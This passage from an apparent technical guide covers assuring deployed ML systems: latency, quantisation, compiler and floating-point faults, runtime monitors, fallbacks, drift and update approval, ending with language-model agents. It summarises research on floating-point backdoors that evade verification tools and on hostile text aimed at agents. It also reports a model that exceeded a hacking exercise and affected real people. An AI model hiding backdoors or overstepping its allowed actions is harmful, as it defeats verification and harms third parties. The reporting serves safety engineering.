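The detector's requirements need to include a limit on latency as well as an accuracy threshold. Latency is the delay between the camera capturing a frame and the result reaching the braking software. At 20 metres a second, a latency of 150 milliseconds adds 3 metres to the stopping distance.

The detector has to find signs within 80 metres, and the car needs 67 metres to stop comfortably. The delay cuts the remaining 13 metres to 10, so the car gets five useful frames instead of six. The illustrative rule of three detections in the last six frames would have to change.

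An average can hide much longer delays. Suppose 99 frames in 100 take 100 milliseconds and the other takes 700:

```
average latency = 0.99 × 100 ms + 0.01 × 700 ms = 106 ms
worst latency   = 700 ms, or 14 metres of travel
```

The slow frame uses up the whole 13-metre margin, even though the average latency looks fine. At ten frames a second, a slow frame occurs about every ten seconds. More frames arrive while the computer is busy, so it must either skip them or fall behind. A better requirement limits the latency of every frame, for example to 150 milliseconds, and counts a late result as a missed sign. Testers should measure latency with every camera running and the computer hot, though the longest delay they observe may still not be the longest possible.

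The network may account for only part of the delay. In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) timed 26 crowd-counting networks on a small computer of the kind used near cameras. For the networks whose running time they split into steps, preparing the image took the longest, so a faster network would have helped little. Energy use ranged from 0.20 to 184 joules per image. At the computer's 40-watt setting, using 184 joules takes 4.6 seconds, which is far too long for a car.

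Memory is a simpler limit, because a network that doesn't fit in it can't run. On a rented server, all of these demands affect the cost per request, which is the hourly cost of the hardware divided by the number of requests it handles in an hour.

### Three ways to shrink a network

Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the output. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of the usual 32. Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher".

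Developers often combine these methods. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the order matters, because each step can change the function that the network computes. *Prune-Quantize-Distill* (2026) puts distillation last, where it recovers some lost accuracy without changing the network's size or speed. The team has to test the final network, because the effects measured for each step separately don't sum to the combined effect. A proof about the teacher doesn't apply to the student, which has different weights.

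Quantisation can change an answer when two labels have similar scores. Eight bits can represent 256 values. If these are spread evenly from −6 to 6, there are 255 steps between them:

```
step size       = 12 / 255 = 0.047

score           before     after rounding
"stop"          2.01       2.00
"no entry"      1.98       2.00
```

Rounding has turned the lead of 0.03 into a tie. If the program breaks ties by taking the first label in its list, and that label is "no entry", the answer changes to "no entry". Rounding inside the network can also reverse the order without a tie, because each final score is a sum of many rounded numbers. If the leading score comes out 0.02 too low and the other 0.02 too high, the other score ends up 0.01 ahead.

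Engineers usually choose the range by running sample images through the network, a step called calibration. A narrower range gives finer steps but clips larger values. With a limit of 6, scores of 7 and 9 would both become 6.

### What quantisation does to accuracy and robustness

Hasan and Peng compared 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions of their 26 networks on four sets of images, which gives 104 comparisons. They also damaged the images in 23 ways, including haze, blur and noise. The 16-bit versions behaved almost exactly like the originals.

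The 8-bit versions were less predictable. On clean images they beat the 32-bit versions in 41 of the 104 comparisons. One network's average error rose from 76 people to 91, while another's fell from 71 to 62 on a different set. Damaging the images raised the error by a smaller percentage for the 8-bit version in 60 comparisons and for the 32-bit version in 44, a split that chance could explain. A carmaker therefore can't assume that quantisation will make its detector more or less robust.

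Using fewer bits didn't always save time either. The 8-bit version was slower than the 16-bit one in 17 of the 104 measurements, and in 13 of those it also used more energy. Slower networks tended to need more conversions between number formats, though Hasan and Peng don't claim that this caused the slowdown. They measured accuracy on a data-centre processor and speed on the small computer, and compiled the networks separately for each, so they didn't measure the accuracy of the code they timed.

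Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, tested YOLO12, a family of object detectors that is closer to the stop-sign case. The last column shows how much of the clean-image score each version lost when the images were noisy:

| Version | mAP on clean images | Time per image | Loss under medium noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, 32-bit | 0.405 | 3.8 ms | 59.3% |
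| Smallest, 16-bit | 0.404 | 2.2 ms | 59.3% |
| Smallest, 8-bit | 0.333 | 2.6 ms | 60.6% |
| Largest, 32-bit | 0.551 | 61.3 ms | 27.2% |
| Largest, 16-bit | 0.551 | 18.2 ms | 27.3% |
| Largest, 8-bit | 0.520 | 18.4 ms | 34.7% |

The two losses combine in the largest detector, whose score on noisy images falls from about 0.40 at 32 bits to about 0.34 at 8 bits. Karimov and colleagues describe the 8-bit versions as the fastest, but in their own measurements the 16-bit version was slightly faster at every size. On that hardware, 8-bit quantisation therefore reduced accuracy without being faster than 16-bit.

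Calibrating with a mixture of clean and damaged images reduced the largest detector's loss under medium noise to 28.1%, but lowered its score on clean images. Under low noise, it helped the second-largest detector and hurt the medium-sized one, so it isn't a dependable remedy.

Quantising a network to 4 bits can do damage that a test on clean images barely shows. In *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026), one image classifier's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.9% on ordinary photographs, but from 39.5% to 33.8% on photographs with very low contrast. A second classifier, ResNet50, lost almost no accuracy, but its file shrank only from 98 to 91 megabytes, so the quantisation probably changed few of its weights. Its result is therefore weak evidence that such networks tolerate 4-bit storage.

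### Compiler and numerical faults

Compilers rearrange a network's calculations to make them faster, and sometimes they introduce mistakes without any error message. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 296 high-priority problems reported over a year in PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. In 57 of them, compiled models silently gave wrong outputs.

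They then studied 116 confirmed bugs of this kind. In the largest group, the program overwrote data in memory after the compiler failed to keep track of which variables shared it. In another, the compiler reused code from an earlier run although the model's internal state had changed. A test that runs the model only once would miss these bugs. Five existing testing tools together caught only 33.8% of the bugs in a benchmark.

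The usual check is differential testing, which here means comparing the outputs of the compiled and uncompiled versions of one network. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports six confirmed bugs that showed up as inconsistent results. The test inputs need to be realistic in size. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 new bugs in three compilers, including one that appeared only with at least 10,000 input values. That bug affected a sum of two terms that nearly cancel, where a tiny rounding difference can be larger than the correct answer.

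Some operations fail on particular values even when the compiler is correct. The standard example in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the logarithm of zero, which produces infinity or "not a number" (NaN). That result then spreads through later calculations. A probability of 0.00000001 is above zero in 32-bit arithmetic but rounds to zero in the 16-bit half-precision format, so compression can cause a fault that never occurred in the trained model.

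When a detector's score is NaN, its output can be the same as for an empty road. Any test of whether NaN is greater than another number is false, so a program that reports a sign when the score exceeds 0.5 will report nothing. Developers usually fix defects that produce NaNs by keeping values within a safe range. The team should also make the software treat a NaN as a failure.

### Why a proof may not hold on the car's computer

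Most verification tools reason about exact numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The result can depend on the precision and on the order of the additions:

```
2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0     32-bit, left to right
2^24 − 2^24 + 1 = 1     32-bit, left to right
2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 1     64-bit, left to right
```

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used sums like these to hide backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits. One added neuron calculates such a sum, and its output switches the network between normal and harmful behaviour. With one backdoor, the network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. With another, which depended on the order of addition, the network scored 0.11% on a graphics processor running PyTorch when it received images one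 at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verification tools, and all of them missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of three order-based ones. The hardest one never activated in the eight environments they tried, but they argue that a sound tool should still catch it, because few users know every order in which their hardware may add numbers. They don't offer such a tool, and they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the deployed system, such as a fixed and known order of operations.

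These networks were built to deceive, so Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether ordinary networks have the same problem. Lipschitz-based certification calculates how fast the top label's lead can shrink as the image changes. For example, if the lead can fall by at most 2 per unit of change, a lead above 0.6 is safe for any change up to 0.3.

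Murray tested a certifier that itself works in exact arithmetic, searching for false certificates on three ordinary image classifiers. The search found them only for input changes of about two millionths or less, and found none at the sizes people normally test.

Murray made the problem occur in practice by altering the networks' weights. The change added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two almost entirely cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.03 to a million changes nothing. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. The other two classifiers had at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

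Murray's remedy requires a larger lead, to allow for the worst rounding error. On the original digit classifier, this lowers the share of certified images only from 95.7% to 95.5%. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, the share falls from 46% to 19%, or to 33% if the team first measures the rounding errors in a more precise run. In half precision, the method certifies nothing. It also assumes standard rounding and a simple type of network, so it can't yet certify the stop-sign detector. Murray lists the competition winner α,β-CROWN among the tools that assume exact arithmetic.

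### Two services whose outputs changed

In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic described three faults in its Claude language models in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. It said that infrastructure bugs alone had caused the poor answers users reported.

The first fault, introduced on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using the coding tool Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the fault affected some users' requests much more often than the overall rate.

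The second was a wrong setting on some servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or parts of words) that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

The third came from a compiler. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler moved some operations to 32 bits. For example, 0.400 and 0.401 round to the same number in that 16-bit format but not in 32-bit, so two parts of a program can pick different tokens as the most probable. The most probable token sometimes disappeared. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. When they removed the workaround in August, believing they had fixed the cause, they exposed another bug, in a fast, approximate search for the top tokens. This bug depended on batch size, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic switched to an exact search and accepted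 a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic's tests missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still get full marks. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and plans to run them continuously on its production systems, where they can catch routing errors that tests on a development machine cannot.

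Outputs can also vary when nothing is broken. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open language model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, with the temperature set to 0 so that the model should always pick the most probable token. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

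Thinking Machines traced such differences to batch size, though many engineers blame them on processors finishing parallel work in an unpredictable order. Batch size is the number of users' requests a server handles together, which depends on how busy the server is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding and occasionally the top token. After the researchers made the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

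In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. If the processor costs an illustrative $3 an hour, a million replies would cost $35 instead of $22. The extra cost may be worthwhile where someone has to reproduce a decision later, though a repeatable system will also reproduce any mistake when given the same input. A car that always processes one frame at a time avoids this cause of variation, but one that groups frames from several cameras may not.

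### Comparing the trained and deployed versions

A carmaker can compare the two versions of its detector as follows:

1. Record the exact weights, compiler, settings and hardware.
2. Give both versions the same raw camera frames, so that the comparison includes the image preparation.
3. Compare the versions after export, after compilation at full precision, and after compression.
4. Check the numerical outputs against a tolerance, then compare the final decisions.
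5. Add extreme values and inputs near decision boundaries.
6. Repeat the runs after restarts, under full load and with every batch size the car will use.
7. Rerun the verification and stress tests on the deployed implementation.

The third step matters because each conversion needs a different tolerance. Compilation at full precision should change scores by perhaps one part in 100,000, while 8-bit rounding may shift them by several hundredths. A single tolerance loose enough for the rounding would hide a compiler bug. Thinking Machines criticises loosening a tolerance whenever a test fails, since the failure may be the only sign of a real fault.

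For the final product, the tolerance should come from the requirements. The detector must place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. If the trained version is wrong by up to 1 metre, conversion may add no more than 0.2 metres of error.

Checking scores takes more care, because a small change matters only near a threshold. Suppose the detector reports a sign when its score exceeds 0.50, and conversion shifts scores by up to 0.04. Only frames that score between 0.46 and 0.54 can switch between a detection and a miss, and an ordinary test set may contain few of them. The team can make more such frames by adding haze to clear images until the trained version's score is just above 0.50.

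A comparison of the trained and deployed versions should count changes in both directions. If the deployed version misses 15 signs that the trained version found, and finds 15 that the trained version missed, the overall score is the same, but the 15 new misses may share a cause, such as low sun.

If the team has already filmed the 14,978 signs that its miss-rate test needs, it can do the last step by replaying the recordings through the car's computer instead of driving the route again. But if the deployed version fails and the team adjusts the quantisation until it passes, those recordings no longer count as independent evidence. The team also has to repeat the comparison after any change to the compiler, drivers or batch size, even if the weights stay the same.

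## Planning monitors, fallbacks and updates

A stop-sign detector that just meets the limit of one missed sign in 5,000 will miss about 20 signs a day across a fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 100 signs daily. Before release, the carmaker has to decide how a car will detect possible errors by the model, what the car will do then, and how engineers will correct the model.

### What a monitor can check

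A runtime monitor watches inputs, outputs or system state in use and triggers a response when something looks wrong. Each type has a different blind spot:

| Monitor | Example for the detector | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Reject a frame that is black or the wrong size | Passes a sharp picture of an unfamiliar sign |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detector | Flag a frame unlike the training images | Unfamiliar inputs are not always misread |
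| Uncertainty estimate | Flag a sign with a score of 0.55 | A sign that the detector never found has no score |
| Independent sensor | Flag a sign-shaped plate that only the laser sensor finds | Adds cost |
| Rule-based limit | Cap the speed when visibility is below 100 metres | Covers only dangers that someone thought of |

Input checks can be more elaborate than the one in the table. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) derives conditions on each input feature by working backwards through the layers from an acceptable output. Inputs that break too many conditions count as untrustworthy. This method suits the paper's example, a diabetes model with eight measurements, better than it suits camera images, because no range of values is right for a single pixel.

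An OOD detector looks for inputs unlike the training data, but such inputs may still be inside the ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a sign detector built for Europe. Chinese signs are outside its ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it, though the network may not have learned that sign from a handful of training images.

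Many OOD detectors use the network's internal values. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this can't work reliably, because a network learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network represented dogs much as it did cats, so a standard detector scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar classes, where 0.5 is chance.

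Published rankings of OOD detectors are also a poor guide to choosing a monitor. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changed with the model in 7 of 13 settings. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs generally do less well at predicting a model's mistakes. A carmaker therefore has to test candidate monitors on its own model's errors.

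In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds runways in simulated images of landings. The first used other sensors to check that the aircraft was on a normal approach. The second rejected images with extreme brightness, saturation, detail or number of edges. The third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections.

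| Monitor | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% of images | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught almost half the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. The error rate fell only from 20.2% across all images to 17.7% among those they accepted. About 22% of the images that the first two monitors rejected contained errors, hardly more than in a random sample. The monitor of internal values did better, with errors in 38% of the images it rejected.

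The ranking reversed when Dario and colleagues damaged the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The image-property monitor rejected all of these, while the monitor of internal values caught few. Under the lightest noise, the image-property monitor still rejected nearly every image, including the 68% that the network got right.

Missed objects need another approach because they may leave no detection whose confidence a monitor could check (*TRIM*, 2026). One option is to track objects over time. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when a nearby pedestrian vanishes from the detector's output without leaving the area. The detector failed in 31 of 100 degraded runs, and the monitor gave a warning in 29 of those 31. It raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%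 per run, which could mean several false alarms a day. The monitor also can't help with a stop sign that the detector never found.

### Calibration and conformal prediction

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. Of 1,000 detections with a score of 0.9, about 900 should be real signs. If only 700 are, the detector is overconfident. Ahmed and colleagues note that networks' scores are often unreliable in this way. Engineers can rescale the scores using labelled images kept out of training, but scores that are calibrated on clear days may still be too high in fog.

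Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful for finding errors. A detector that gives every box a score of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores can't show which 30% are wrong.

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For a sign classifier and a rate of 95%, it works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on 999 new labelled signs.
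2. For each sign, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right label.
3. Sort these values from smallest to largest and take the 950th. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. In use, report every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

If the classifier gives "stop" 0.55, "give way" 0.30 and every other label less than 0.20, the set is "stop" and "give way", and the car can prepare to stop. A bad classifier produces large sets, which can trigger a fallback.

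The guarantee holds for any classifier, but it requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that the 999 signs and the new one were equally likely to have arrived in any order. Signs sampled at random under the same conditions meet this requirement. It is violated if the 999 signs were filmed in summer and the new one in December, or if 40 frames of each sign are treated as 40 separate examples.

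The 95% is also an average. If a tenth of signs appear in fog, sets that are right 99% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog average 95%. The method needs at least 4,999 labelled signs to meet the detector's limit of 1 in 5,000, and even then it covers only signs that the detector has found.

### Why most alarms are false

Rare events make even a good monitor hard to use. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is outside the ODD, and an OOD detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 100,000 frames:

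```
outside the ODD:     100 frames     95 correct alarms
inside the ODD:   99,900 frames  4,995 false alarms

share of alarms that are correct = 95 / 5,090 = 1.9%
```

At ten frames a second, the car would get about 1,800 false alarms an hour. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 frame in 1,000. Waiting for several alarms in a row helps less than expected, because an unusual bridge may look unfamiliar in every frame.

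Other information can change the base rate. If a weather report means that 1 frame in 10 is likely to be outside the ODD, 68% of the same detector's alarms are correct. The carmaker can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. The car might only save the frame for engineers after a single alarm, slow down after a run of alarms, and stop if another sensor confirms an alarm.

In Asaadi and colleagues' system, software commands the taxiing aircraft to continue, slow down or stop, based on a statistical model's estimate of its position. They count the aircraft as no longer safely on course when the probability that it is more than two metres from the centre line reaches 30%. Engineers chose this threshold to avoid both runway departures and needless stops.

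In one test under an overcast sky, the network's own estimates detected only 1% of the moments when the aircraft had strayed too far. The statistical model detected 99%, but raised a false alarm in 20% of the safe moments.

### Handing control to a simpler system

When a monitor raises an alarm, something else has to control the vehicle. In one common design, the vehicle is normally driven by a complex controller that uses the network, and the backup is a simpler controller that engineers have fully verified. A switch repeatedly checks whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe if it took over one step later. If not, the switch hands control to the backup immediately.

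For stop signs, the reserve controller could brake for every junction on the stored map where the car must stop. Suppose it takes half a second to respond and can brake at 5 metres per second squared:

```
switching distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)
                   = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5)
                   = 50 metres
```

The main controller should start to brake gently 67 metres from the line. If the car is still at full speed at 50 metres, the reserve controller brakes hard. This rule depends only on speed and distance, so engineers can prove it with the methods used for control loops. But the proof holds only if the car brakes as hard as assumed. On a slippery road that halves the braking, the car needs 90 metres to stop, so the reserve controller takes over 40 metres too late.

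Planning must also account for the monitor's own delay. Asaadi and colleagues predict the aircraft's position six steps ahead, or about two seconds, based on how long an aircraft that has strayed two metres takes to leave the runway. A monitor that took three seconds to recognise the problem would be too slow to help, however accurate it was.

The two controllers also must not fail for the same reason. If each fails at 1 junction in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail at 1 in a million. If 5% of each controller's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a lost power supply or a wrong position on the map, both fail at about 1 in 20,000, or about 50 times as often.

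Asaadi and colleagues' design has this weakness because their statistical model uses the same camera images as the network and takes the network's estimates as inputs. A dirty lens could therefore mislead both. The map doesn't depend on the camera, but a temporary sign at roadworks can still make both channels fail. The team should list everything the two channels share, including sensors, power, clocks, training data and maps, and test what happens when each shared item fails.

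Stopping can be dangerous, for example in a tunnel or on a level crossing, so the reserve controller needs a safe place to stop as well as a way to brake.

### SMIRK, a monitored braking system

SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system, illustrates the drawbacks a monitor can have. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it for a driving simulator and published it with a full safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). Its ODD is limited to rural roads in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian.

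SMIRK brakes only after a chain of checks:

1. Radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. An autoencoder checks whether the detected figure resembles the training data.
4. A rule engine rejects physically implausible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If every check passes, the car brakes.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar object. SMIRK doesn't brake for such an object, and once the monitor has rejected an object, it never accepts that object again.

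Ignoring an unfamiliar object makes sense only because SMIRK assists a human driver. Borg and colleagues reasoned that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but can do nothing about sudden braking for no reason. In a driverless car, ignoring the object would usually be more dangerous than braking.

The independent test images contained pedestrians, cubes and pyramids. Within 80 metres of the car, the monitor had these effects:

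| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The monitor rejected every cube and pyramid, but it also multiplied the number of missed pedestrians by 14. All 2,762 additional misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 92% of them were images of men. The only man in these test images was a construction worker, who was not in the training data. The monitor may therefore have rejected him because of his clothes, although the ODD includes road workers. It added only 20 misses on the developers' own test images, which contained no such worker.

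SMIRK still passed its tests, but the results use a looser limit than the written requirement. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, while the results allow 3%. With its monitor, the system had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, which meets only the looser limit.

In the simulator, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and never braked for a simple shape. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25. In one collision, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hardly slowed before impact. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres a second. Braking in all 25 scenarios supports only the claim that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 11% of such cases.

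Borg and colleagues switch the monitor off for objects within 10 metres of the car because the autoencoder couldn't reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at that range. They had first given the autoencoder the whole camera image, and it detected big changes such as nightfall or heavy fog but not small objects. A real car might need one monitor for the surroundings and another for the objects in them.

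### People as a fallback

A person who checks a model's output is another component with a failure rate. Suppose reviewers look at the 5,090 alarms from the base-rate example and confirm 76 of the 95 real ones, or 80%. They remove most of the false alarms but also reject 19 real ones, so the monitor and reviewers together miss 24 of the 100 frames outside the ODD, compared with 5 for the monitor alone. After hours of false alarms, reviewers may confirm fewer than 80% of the real ones.

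People also come to rely on a system that usually works. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. US crash investigators called such distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency". The car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber kept the vehicle's built-in emergency braking off whenever the car was driving itself and relied on the driver to act.

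One crash isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, so the deployer should measure how often its own reviewers catch errors. It can mix known errors into their normal work without telling them which cases these are. If they find 48 of 60, their true detection rate is probably between about 68% and 89%. The deployer can then use that rate, instead of assuming 100%, to decide whether review is worth its cost.

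The test should give the driver only as much time to take over as they would have on the road. At 20 metres a second, a driver who needs five seconds to take over travels 100 metres, which is further than the detector's 80-metre range.

### Watching the model after release

A model can get worse without any change to its weights. Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input doesn't. A loose camera mount or an unusually foggy winter would cause this. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, so a borrower with a given income may be a good risk one year and a bad risk in a recession the next.

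Ordinary system checks may not reveal either problem. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, points out that a model's performance can fall while processor and memory use stay normal. The review also found that few of the proposed monitoring tools had been evaluated in realistic production settings.

For each decision, the team should log the time, the exact model and software versions, the output, the monitors' readings and the action taken. Storing every camera frame would be expensive and would record many passers-by, so the car might keep only frames around alarms plus a random sample, which could reveal errors that the monitors missed.

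The team also needs true outcomes to compare with the logs. A carmaker can often get them within days by checking the detector's output against the map, but a mortgage lender may wait years to learn who defaults. Until then, the lender can watch for changes in the inputs, but these don't show whether the model's errors have increased.

Even fast outcomes take time to add up. Suppose a model's normal error rate is 1%, and the team wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

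```
outcomes = ((1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / 0.01)²
         ≈ 800
```

Here 1.645 is the normal-curve value for a one-sided 5% test, and 0.842 is the value for 80% power. At 50 labelled outcomes a day, collecting enough of them takes 16 days. Detecting a rise in the stop-sign detector's miss rate from 1 in 5,000 to 2 in 5,000 takes about 40,000 labelled signs.

A team that runs a separate 5% test every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it needs a stricter threshold for each test. It might use a lower threshold to start an investigation and a higher one to withdraw the model.

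Withdrawal usually means rollback, a return to the previous version. The team has to keep that version's weights, compiler and settings, and practise restoring them, because an old model may not run with a new camera driver. Rollback undoes a bad update but doesn't help if the car's environment has changed, since the old model will have the same problem. In that case the car needs a narrower ODD or a different fallback.

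The team should also decide in advance who can stop the service at night, what counts as an incident and which regulators it must inform. An incident report should include the raw inputs and exact versions, so engineers can replay the failure. Hodge and colleagues add that the system should log any evidence that would invalidate its safety case. If the safety case is based on one missed sign in 5,000 and the logged rate is one in 2,000, the approval no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt.

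### Approving updates in advance

Retraining creates a new model, which would normally need a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers seek authorisation for such changes in advance. Under FDA's non-binding *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes its intended changes in a plan when it first applies to sell a device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

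FDA's 2024 edition sets out the plan's three parts, which a carmaker could copy:

| Part of the plan | Content | Example for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Retrain the same network on more UK images |
| Modification protocol | How to manage data, retrain, evaluate and release | Pass every original test on fresh verification data |
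| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and how to reduce the risks | Better detection in fog, but possible new misses in low sun |

The plan should also state what it excludes. Adding snow to the ODD or moving the camera would change the hazards, so neither belongs in a plan for routine retraining. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance explains which changes still need a new application and includes a flowchart for deciding.

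Approving updates in advance makes the update protocol as important as the model. The protocol has to limit how often the team reuses test images, but new images are expensive. Testing twelve updates a year on 14,978 new signs each would require about 180,000 signs.

Small losses can also accumulate. If the rule allows each update to find 0.5 percentage points fewer signs in fog than the version before, ten updates could lose 5 points without breaking it. The protocol should therefore compare every new version with both the previous version and the one the regulator originally approved.

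The carmaker can then release an update to a few cars first, such as 50 out of 1,000. If each of the 50 passes 100 signs a day, together they pass 5,000 and would miss about one at the permitted miss rate. An update that misses 1 sign in 100 would miss about 50 on the first day, and the carmaker could roll it back before it reached the other 950 cars.

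## Assuring language models and agents with open-ended uses

A stop-sign detector takes one kind of input and does one job, while a language model accepts almost any text. An agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and feeds the result of each action back to the model until the model finishes the task. SR 26-2 does not cover these systems, and several steps that work for the detector give weaker evidence about them.

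| Step | Stop-sign detector | Agent that handles refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ODD | Roads, weather and light | Anything a customer might type or upload |
| Decide the right answer | The sign is there or it isn't | Two managers may disagree about a scratched kettle |
| Test difficult inputs | Fog, glare, an occasional sticker | Text written to make the agent break its rules |
| Count independent tests | One sign hardly affects the next | Each action changes the next input |
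| Freeze the model | The carmaker keeps the weights | A supplier may change the model without notice |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains, so the applications' owners can't always keep the version they tested. Developers also discover much of what such a model can do only after training it.

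Tests of single replies would not reveal how errors build up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes a 20-step task correctly only 82% of the time.

The failure rate per attempt also understates the risk from hostile text, because an attacker can keep trying after the model handles an attempt correctly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the wording that worked.

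### A refund agent, step by step

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to answer 1,000 refund requests a day and pay up to $100 without asking anyone. The figures are invented, but the procedure suits most agents:

1. Narrow the use and the permissions.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes.
3. Test the whole agent on representative tasks.
4. Probe for misuse.
5. Grade the results with a method that people have checked.
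6. Retest when the model, the prompt or the tools change.

The shop could write "never refund more than $100" in the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The model would usually comply, but nobody can show that it always will. A check in ordinary code is stronger:

```
pay = (order.customer == signed_in_customer
       and not order.refunded
       and 0 < amount <= min(order.price, 100)
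       and refunded_today + amount <= 30000)
```

The model can only propose a refund, and this code decides whether to pay it. Programmers can trace and test the check like any other software, including the case where two requests arrive together and both pass before either counts towards the daily total. If an attacker takes complete control of the model, the shop loses at most $30,000 a day. The $100 limit alone would not guarantee that, since the agent could refund thousands of orders.

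An agent that doesn't need a web browser for its task shouldn't have one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case where a model had more access than its task required. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

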